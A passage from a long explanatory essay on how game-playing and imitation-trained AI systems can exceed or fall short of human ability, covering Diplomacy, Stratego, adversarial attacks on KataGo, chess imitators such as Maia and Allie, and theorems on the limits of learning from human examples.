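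Games with partners have no such guarantee. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. A program that practises with copies of itself may settle on keeping left and score 1 every time, but it will then score 0 with people who keep right. More practice with its copies won't help, because it already plays perfectly with them.

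In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and can rarely advance without another player's support. Researchers at Meta trained an agent from scratch through self-play on a version without conversation. Their approach produced superhuman play in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game the agent's style was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started with human games. It had learned conventions for cooperating that the others didn't share, and the researchers concluded that self-play alone might never be enough for superhuman Diplomacy.

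They then trained agents to win while staying close to human play. If τ(a) is the probability that a network trained by imitation gives to an action a, and Q(a) is the action's estimated value, the new agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

λ sets how strongly human habits influence the agent's choice of moves. Suppose people choose a conventional move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the agent estimates the moves' values at 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays the unusual move 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it plays that move more than 99.9% of the time. As λ goes from large to very small, the agent shifts from imitating people to choosing moves only by its own estimates of value.

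Two agents of this kind played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Staying close to human play evidently didn't limit them to human-level play. It helped because playing Diplomacy well partly means predicting what six other people will do, and human games contain information about this that self-play can't supply.

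### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego is a two-player game in which each player tries to capture the other's flag. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and the opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so a program can't consider every possibility as the best poker programs do.

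Hidden information also makes it harder to say what a good move is. In Go, a position has the same value however the players reached it. In Stratego, advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one can work well, but only if the player doesn't do it too often. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that, according to the researchers, a bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it.

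Self-play can fail badly in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock learns that paper beats it and switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each switch improves its play against the current opponent, but the program gets no better overall. It should instead play each option a third of the time, and a common way to get it there is to change its strategy in small steps and penalise it for becoming too predictable.

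In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play, using a method of this general kind. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash did not use search because the number of hidden arrangements made existing search methods unworkable. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. The best humans were still better, even though the training would have cost millions of dollars at commercial prices.

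Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues got much further with Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, 2025). It learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as the earlier effort, and used about one five-hundredth of the computing budget. Those figures cover only the final training run, and the experiments that led up to it presumably cost more.

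Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Early in training, while the program played badly, the researchers let it change quickly but penalised it heavily for departing from random play. As it improved, they reduced both the penalty and the size of the changes. If they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved rapidly at first and then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

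They also found a way to search. Another network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player has seen so far. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to sample possible boards. It tries each candidate move on them, plays both sides forward for a limited number of moves, and averages the predicted results. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.26 seconds per move in the evaluation. Ataraxos didn't search during training, because searching slowed down game generation by more than it seemed to be worth.

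In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16. The conditions favoured Niemeijer, because the games were spread over three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received extra money for every win and draw. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

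Hidden information no longer looks like much of an obstacle to self-play. Zewe reports that the system, published in *Nature* in September 2026, has also outperformed top human players at other strategic games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar success in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, with a game whose players also can't see everything. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

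Fast simulation was crucial to both projects. The Stratego simulator handled about 10 million moves per second on one graphics processor, and the Generals.io simulator produced over 40 million frames per second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. That condition is hard to meet outside games, and cheaper training does little to make it easier.

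### An amateurish program that beats KataGo

A program that beats a champion may still play worse than people in some positions. KataGo, an open-source Go program, had all the advantages Go offers for self-play and far more training than it needed to surpass the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attempt to find an opponent that could still beat it.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to copy it. And when its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move, instead of its own. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights.

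The adversary would have learned almost nothing from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that are certain to be captured. When KataGo wasn't searching, the adversary could get it to pass before clearing those stones away. The adversary then passed as well and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

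A new adversary, trained in the same way against the repaired KataGo, led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

This adversary trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo. At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human in ordinary play, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

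The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

A person can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then played against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server without computer help. He won more than 90% of the games. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

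### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which eventually won none of 50 games against a version running 32 simulations per move. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it learned a slightly different ring attack and started winning again.

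*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this defence after a further year of training, along with two others. In one, the researchers trained KataGo and the adversary alternately for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack before they looked for the next. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to track.

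The table gives the win rates of ring attacks against KataGo and the new program.

| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with attack positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
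| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A completely different attack also worked against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then be blocked by a rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but it worked less well against deeper searches.

The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. Attackers also had to work harder than before. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a defender who could find attacks with much less computation might eventually catch up with attackers. As of 2024, however, no Go program was as hard to fool in this way as an ordinary human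 player. People can learn to deal with these rings from a short explanation, and they don't find one variant much harder than another.

### Why self-play missed the rings

Losing games corrects a network that overrates a kind of position, but only if its opponent can win from there. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network and usually misjudges the same positions. If KataGo rates a large ring as safe, the copy it is playing against will too, and won't try to capture it. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe.

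Self-play may also rarely produce the positions that an adversary exploits. A program learns mostly about the positions that its own style of play leads to, and the adversary wins by steering the game into other ones. The network then has to extrapolate from dissimilar examples, and its training has not tested whether it does so correctly.

Search can't easily make up for this, since it averages evaluations from the same network. If the network is wrong about nearly every position until just before the capture, the search will keep rating the position as safe unless it reaches the capture. That would explain why even 10 million simulations helped only partly.

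In theory, some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They require the learner to repeatedly find the best possible response to its opponents' past play. Real programs play a limited number of games and make small adjustments to an imperfect network, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The vision transformer's defeat makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play against a single, identical opponent as a likely remaining candidate. But missing positions can't fully explain the failure, because KataGo had thousands of ring positions in its later training and still failed on new variants that look much the same to people. It seems to have learned the particular examples without the simple general idea, which may be a weakness of neural networks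 more than of self-play.

Training against more varied opponents, as AlphaStar did, might help. So might methods for games with hidden information, which are designed to find strategies that are hard to exploit. Training an adversary against Ataraxos in the same way would be interesting, because we would learn much more from a search over millions of games than from Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in 20.

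### Superhuman on average

A program's strength can mean its average score against the opponents it is likely to meet, which Elo ratings are meant to measure, or its score against whichever opponent is worst for it. A program with an excellent average can still do terribly against that one opponent.

A rare weakness barely affects a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo's mistake turns a win into a loss in one game out of 10,000 against ordinary opponents of its own strength. Its expected score falls by 0.0001. Near an even score, one Elo point corresponds to about 0.0014 in expected score, so its rating falls by about 0.07 points. Developers who compare versions of a program over a few hundred games would never notice the drop, and training would provide very little signal for correcting the mistake.

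In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who first developed KataGo, says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies of KataGo's weaknesses, says his team has started calling them "typically superhuman". These descriptions seem about right, because KataGo is far better than the best human against opponents who play ordinary Go, but worse than an amateur at recognising that certain groups are in danger.

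KataGo is still stronger on average than the best human, and it got there without copying human games, so this weakness doesn't show that human ability is a ceiling. People handle these positions better than the program does, so the flaw doesn't come from a limit on what they could demonstrate or judge. If anything, a few human lessons about rings might have helped it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair. No one can play millions of games against a fixed copy of a human champion to look for a losing habit, so we don't know what such a search would find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did. The expert who beat KataGo without a computer's help learned the method from the adversary's games.

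Still, people can now learn the attack, so "under stated conditions" has to include what the opponent knows. A professional who wants advice on an ordinary opening can rely on KataGo's average strength. Someone who bets on KataGo against any challenger has to consider its worst-case play, because people who know the attack are the most likely to accept the bet.

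## Can a system that only imitates people outperform them?

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo surpassed the best human players by learning from who won each game. A system that only imitates people doesn't get this feedback, and in the simplest case it provably can't do better than the best person it copies. But the proof depends on assumptions that are easy to violate, and chess programs that violate them have outperformed every player they learned from, at least when those players were weak.

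### An average can't beat its best member

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the simple case for a group of k experts who all face the same positions. Expert i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each position in the training data, one expert supplies the move, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. The learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern, so it reproduces the data exactly. Its probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities:

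f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Now give each move a reward, and let R(f) be the average reward of a player who picks moves with the probabilities f. That average weights each move's reward by its probability, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The demonstration limit can be stated as a theorem. An imitator's average can never exceed that of the best player it imitates, and can equal it only if all the players are equally good. For example, if three players average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their imitator averages 0.6.

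The theorem covers an imitator that picks its moves at random, in the same proportions as they appear in the data, but a trained network can be used to choose moves in other ways.

### Playing the most likely move

Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and 30% play each of two blunders. The good move is worth 1 and a blunder is worth 0. A perfect imitator that samples its moves scores 0.4 on average, as the proof implies. An imitator that always plays its most likely move scores 1, because this is equivalent to taking a vote among the players, and the good move gets the most votes.

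Choosing the most common human move can also do worse than sampling from human moves. If 70% of players make the same tempting mistake and 30% find the right move, sampling is right 30% of the time, while choosing the most common move is never right.

The imitator beats even the best player, not just the average one, when different people find the good move in different positions, so that everyone blunders sometimes but the most common move is seldom a blunder. If the same 40% of players found the good move in every position, each of them would also score 1, and the vote would only tie with them.

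A temperature τ, applied to the move probabilities as AlphaGo Zero applied it to visit counts, gives settings between sampling from those probabilities (τ = 1) and always playing the most likely move (τ approaching 0). In the first position, the good move's share rises from 0.4 at τ = 1 to 0.47 at τ = 0.5 and 0.90 at τ = 0.1. In the second, it falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and then to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always playing the most likely move outperforms the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

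They also describe two cases in which an imitator must outperform the people it imitates. One case involves a single teacher. In an example with invented numbers, the teacher chooses the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30 legal moves. The random pick is sometimes the best move too, so the teacher plays the best move 71% of the time overall. An imitator that always plays the teacher's most common move plays the best move every time.

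The other case has ten specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. In any position, one specialist plays the best move and the other nine guess. The best move's share is 0.13 and every other move's share is 0.03, so the vote always picks the best move. Real players who don't know the best move rarely spread their guesses so evenly over the legal moves.

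### Chess networks trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks called ChessFormer, each with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The training games came from Lichess, a free chess site, which recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. For each network, the researchers kept only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. ChessFormer learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being shown a board or given the rules.

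Each network then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The ratings use Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first network's 500-point lead over the strongest players in its data corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against them. Both networks surpassed the strongest players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 didn't do so at any temperature.

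To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the network trained on the weakest players had played at the low temperature, and compared each move with 100 moves sampled from the same network at τ = 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then giving away a piece. If each player does that at a different moment, the vote removes most of the blunders and changes little else.

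Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players' choices aren't varied enough. They measured variety by entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally popular. Across roughly 3,000 common positions for each rating cap, entropy fell as the cap rose. On their account, a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

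This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Between the first 16 moves and the endgame, most positions occur only once in the data, so nobody can measure how much people's choices in them vary. Entropy also can't distinguish agreement on a good move from agreement on a mistake. If there are three legal moves and players split 70–30 between a good move and a mistake, the scaled entropy is 0.56 whichever move the 70% chose, but the vote scores 1 if they chose the good move and 0 if they chose the mistake.

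Another possible explanation is that a network of that size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board. None of the three networks got much higher than that, whatever data it was trained on.

### Strong players are harder to outvote

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes an earlier, unintended case of the same effect in Maia, a set of nine chess networks meant to play like people. The networks resemble AlphaZero's, but each trained on 12 million human games from one rating range between 1100 and 1900, and they play without search.

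Every version of Maia played above the level of its training games. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the weakest version to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes that many players share do not average out, so even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

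A larger experiment shows how the effect changes with the players' strength. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024; the lead author is a different Zhang) trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games by players of all levels. Allie takes both players' ratings as input, so users can ask it to play like a beginner or a grandmaster. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, then played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people.

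The Maia trained on 1100-rated players performed at 1251 against opponents of about that level. The strongest Maia, trained on 1900-rated players, performed at 2138 against opponents rated around 2500. Both ratings are well above those of the players in the training data, which is in line with the idea of a committee. Allie's results fit that idea less neatly.

| How Allie chose its moves | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
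|---|---|---|
| Sampling, set to the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most likely move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| With search, 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| With search, more simulations where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

The 1799 in the second row means little more than that Allie won nearly all of those games, since such large leads are hard to measure.

In the right-hand column, playing the most likely move gained Allie about 120 points over sampling, so the vote did remove some noise. But Allie was still 240 points weaker than the players it was imitating, which gives it an expected score of only about 20% against them. With strong players, the imitator's main problem is that it fails to reproduce something they do well, rather than that it copies their mistakes.

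A network that imitates strong players without search probably lacks their ability to calculate. A strong player looks several moves ahead before choosing, but the game record shows only the choice, so the network has to predict the result of that thinking in a single pass. KataGo's developers similarly compare the predictions of their network trained on human Go games to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" ("reading" is Go players' word for calculation). AlphaGo's imitation network also appears to have been weaker than the strong amateurs it copied.

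If this is right, search should make an imitator more humanlike as well as stronger, and it does. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022) reports that in chess and Go, a search that penalises moves for straying from an imitation network's choices plays better and predicts human moves better than the network alone. With Allie, search improved the predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

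Allie learned only from human games, using their results to learn to estimate who was winning. With its most effective kind of search, which those estimates guided, it performed at a rating of 2528 against 2500-rated players. This matches the demonstrators but doesn't surpass them. It also isn't pure imitation, because the search works out consequences that no demonstrator wrote down.

### Choosing the right specialist

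Another weak point in the proof about averages is its assumption that each expert is equally likely to answer any question, but people usually choose what they write about.

Suppose that a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is right about 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones. Over an even mixture of questions, each is right 60% of the time. Now train an imitator on text in which the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers and the doctor 80% of the medical ones. Even if it only samples, it is right with probability

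0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The imitator outperforms both the lawyer and the doctor without voting. If each of them had written half the answers in each field, it would have scored 0.6, the same as either of them. If people had mainly written about what they didn't understand, so that the lawyer supplied only 20% of the legal answers and the doctor only 20% of the medical ones, it would have scored 0.42.

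Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the general condition. Let r_a and r_b be the average rewards of two experts on a question, and g_a and g_b the probabilities that each of them is the one who answers it. An imitator that samples can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over all questions. In words, the person who knows more about a question has to be, on the whole, the person more likely to write about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both kinds of question.

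The condition seems to hold for most subjects, but Cunningham points out some where it doesn't. The people who write most about conspiracy theories tend not to be the best informed about them, and most text about Virgos' personality traits comes from people who believe in astrology. When he asked GPT-4 about Virgos in 2023, it listed their traits as fact.

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It can remove noise, follow the right specialist, or combine knowledge spread across several sources. They tested all three with simulated experts, whose knowledge they could control exactly.

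The researchers began with a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced all the names with invented ones so that no language model could have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert had some of the facts right and others wrong, and wrote short paragraphs of sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." They trained language models on these paragraphs and then tested whether the models could complete statements correctly.

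In the test of noise removal, each expert got 20% of the facts right and made its mistakes independently. After training on 100 such experts, the model completed over 80% of the statements correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed near 20%. The most likely answer was usually right because about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer to any question. If the other 80 scatter over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only one or two votes.

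In the test of specialists, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model could become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly within their own areas. Accuracy rose steadily as the experts kept more closely to those areas.

These experiments confirm that the mechanisms work when their conditions hold. They can't show how often those conditions hold for human writing, because the researchers built them into the experiments.

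### Putting together what nobody knows

Removing noise and choosing specialists both require someone in the data to know the answer, but the remaining route, combining what different people know, does not. One expert might know which country a composer was born in, and another might know that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the composer's birth country, but a model that learned both facts might.

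Cunningham's formal model has a version of this in which the answer is exact. Take three unknown numbers, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Ana has observed that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 8 and that w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 4, from which she can deduce that w₂ = 2. Ben has also observed the total of 8, and that w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 6, so he knows that w₃ = 1. Neither can say what w₁ − w₂ − w₃ is. A learner that fits both sets of observations finds that w₁ = 5 and the answer is 2. (The particular numbers are invented.)

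That learner succeeds because it assumes the right kind of pattern, here addition and subtraction. Language models have to find the pattern themselves, and Abreu and colleagues found that they do this rather badly. The team trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that some expert could answer alone. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that needed facts from two experts, it got 34% right, while simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, got 20%.

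Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised this to 37%. Having the model write the intermediate step before answering raised it to over 60%. The knowledge was already in the model, and a little computation while answering made more of it usable. The researchers note that naming the country first turns one question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could. Their preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do only slightly better without this help.

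### Different assumptions and tacit knowledge

Three of Cunningham's five mechanisms correspond closely to these routes. He calls them noise, specialization and interpolation. His other two are more speculative.

An imitator may have better priors than people, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect, and so may draw conclusions closer to the truth from the same data. Research going back to the 1950s provides some evidence for this. It found that simple linear formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information. But those formulas usually learned from patients' actual outcomes, so they are doubtful evidence of what imitators can do. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people because of its priors.

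He does give a thought experiment, in which a model is trained on astronomical records containing a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on June 16, it should answer as an astronomer would, and get it wrong. If someone instead gives it the words "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" to continue, it should predict the observation itself, and its prediction may follow the cycle. The model would then perform at the human level on the first prompt and above it on the second.

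The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which lets people recognise an attractive picture or a persuasive text that they couldn't have produced. A model that learns to predict these judgements can score thousands of candidates and keep the best. Cunningham cites a project that trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the comparison may be unfair because the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. Searching for the highest predicted rating also goes beyond imitation, so the judgement limit applies instead.

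### Predicting people and being people

The Venus example shows the difference between what a model can predict and how it behaves when someone asks it a question. Much of the argument about language models depends on this distinction.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can demand more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who wants to write "10,403, 101, 103" can start with the two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes are large enough, no known method could factor their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, although writing the line would still be easy.

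Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. Scientists report their results after running an experiment, but a model has to guess them from the methods. A person may spend days writing an essay, while the model gets only a brief computation for each word. Predicting someone's mistakes can also require knowing more than that person does. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress, who isn't necessarily as error-prone as her character just because she correctly guesses and performs the character's errors.

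He concludes that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some readers objected to this step, and I think they were right, because being human isn't a task with a set standard for success, and people too could always be better at what they do.

 Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, which is that the training keeps rewarding better predictions after a model has reached human ability.

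The narrower claim is correct, so a model trained on human text can gain from exceeding people. That doesn't mean training will find the improvements. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers, even though doing so would improve their predictions.

In chess, search improved Allie's predictions of strong players, so predicting them seems to take some of their skill at calculation. But the better predictor can be the weaker player, as when the network trained on human games predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network but played worse.

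*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new network design, unrelated to ChessFormer, and uses it to build Maia-3, now the best predictor of human chess moves. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves correctly without search, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search, and does so with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. The researchers also used the design in Leela Chess Zero, which learns from engine games instead of human ones. It added over 100 Elo points to a program already far stronger than any person. The same design can therefore be used to imitate people or to outperform them, depending on what the network learns to predict.

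Even a perfect predictor would normally behave like the people it predicts. Given the opening moves of a game between two beginners, it would continue with beginners' moves, because those are the most likely. Its play can therefore be a misleading guide to its ability. Allie's network, for example, performs at 1134 or 2136 depending mainly on the rating its users enter, so someone who had tried only the lower setting would underestimate it by about a thousand points.

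### Asking for someone who doesn't exist

If a model's behaviour depends on whom it is imitating, perhaps a user could ask it to imitate someone better than anyone in its data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether predicting the next word could ever surpass human performance. He answered that predicting words well requires understanding the thoughts and feelings that produced them. He argued that a model that understood how people's characteristics shape what they do could work out how a person with far greater mental ability would behave, even if no such person had ever existed. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

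Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a 2021 system trained on recorded attempts at a task and their scores. When users asked for a higher score than any in the data, it could do better than the best recorded attempt.

Allie's results suggest the opposite. When its developers set it to imitate a 2500-rated player and always chose the move it rated most likely, it played at about 2260. A network that can't match the strong players in its data is unlikely to extrapolate to a level above all of them. But Allie is small, and without search it chooses each move in a single pass, so its failure may be weak evidence about a large language model that can reason at length before answering.

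Sutskever's argument depends on models generalising well, and he has since expressed doubts that they do. In November 2025 he told Patel that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do so much better on tests than in real use. Imagining a wiser person than any who has lived is a very demanding kind of generalisation, and the result would be hard to check without a verifier.

### Text that records more than people

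The internet includes data that didn't originate in a human mind, such as games between chess engines, tables of weather measurements, and the output of computer programs. To predict a game between two copies of Stockfish, a model would have to play chess about as well as Stockfish, which is much better than any human. So training data can contain more than human ability, even if people wrote it down.

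Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe a network from 2024 that learned from evaluations of positions by the chess engine Stockfish and reached grandmaster level without search. It plays better than nearly all people, so it is a good reply to the claim that language models can't exceed people. It doesn't refute the demonstration limit, because its demonstrator was Stockfish, which is far stronger than grandmasters, and the network may well play worse than Stockfish.

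How much a language model can gain this way depends on the subject. In chess, it can learn from millions of engine games, and in astronomy and meteorology, from long records of measurements. In law or history, almost all the text comes from people, and the model has no superhuman lawyer or historian to copy.

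## When do human examples and human judgement set a real limit?

When a model has only people to learn from, the mistakes they share set the limit, because the others largely average out.

### Errors that people share

Suppose many people guess strangers' ages from photographs, and a model learns to predict their guesses. Each guess has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 years. Everyone also guesses 3 years too low on average, perhaps because people in photographs tend to look younger than they are. One person's typical error (the root mean square) is then

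√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 years

If we average n people's guesses about the same photograph, the random part shrinks and the shared part stays:

√(10²/n + 3²)

The error of the average guess is 4.4 years for ten people, 3.2 for a hundred and 3.0 for ten thousand. A model trained on enough guesses behaves like the average of a large crowd, even if each photograph has only one guess, because it can learn the pattern across similar photographs but can't predict the random part of each guess.

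The limit is real, since more guesses, however many, won't bring the model's error below 3 years. But the model is more than three times as accurate as any of the people it learned from.

If the numbers are swapped, so that the random error is 3 years and the shared error is 10, each person's typical error is still 10.4 years, but the model's can't fall below 10, so it barely improves on them. People's individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a model can surpass them. Measuring how much they disagree isn't enough either, because disagreement reflects only the random error. If ten people all guess 40, they may all be right or all be wrong by the same amount, and someone has to look up the birth date to find out.

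### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, turns this kind of limit into a theorem about "Human-Bounded Intelligence". The theorem concerns a learner that sees an input X (a photograph) and a human label S (a guess), but never the truth Y* (the person's age). A supervision channel connects them, which is a rule giving the probability of each label for a given input and truth. In one simple version, the label is

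S = Y* + ε + b(X) + (q(Y*) − Y*)

Here ε is random noise and b(X) is a systematic bias that can depend on the input. The function q describes compression, where people give different true values the same label, as when they round ages to the nearest decade.

Let R_H(f) be the average loss of a predictor f when we score it against the human labels, and R*(f) its average loss against the truth. The theorem makes three assumptions, besides some technical conditions:

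- All the learner's information about the truth comes through the human labels.
- With enough data, training finds a predictor that fits the labels as well as possible.
- The predictors that best fit the labels are not the ones that best fit the truth. Even the most accurate of them has a loss R* that exceeds the lowest possible one by some amount γ_H, greater than zero.

It concludes that, however much data the learner gets, its excess error stays at or above γ_H.

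The proof takes only a few lines because the last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If the best fit to human labels is not the best fit to the truth, a learner that converges on the best fit to the labels will fall short of the truth. The theorem can't establish whether real human labels have such a gap, or how large it is.

A positive floor also doesn't limit a model to human-level performance. In the age example, γ_H is 3² = 9 in squared error, while each person's squared error is 109. Random noise adds 100 to every predictor's loss against the labels, so it doesn't change which predictor fits them best and adds nothing to the floor. Rodriguez Dominguez lists noise as one of the floor's three components, alongside bias and compression, but noise that averages to zero drops out with squared error and unlimited data.

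The paper derives similar limits in six mathematical frameworks, and at least one of these results is false as stated. According to that theorem, if people's bias varies at all between behaviours, a system that learns to maximise human approval must produce a worse result than one that maximises true quality. But suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and people score them 2, 4 and 6. The bias varies, yet the best answer still gets the highest score. Bias does harm here only if it changes which answer scores highest.

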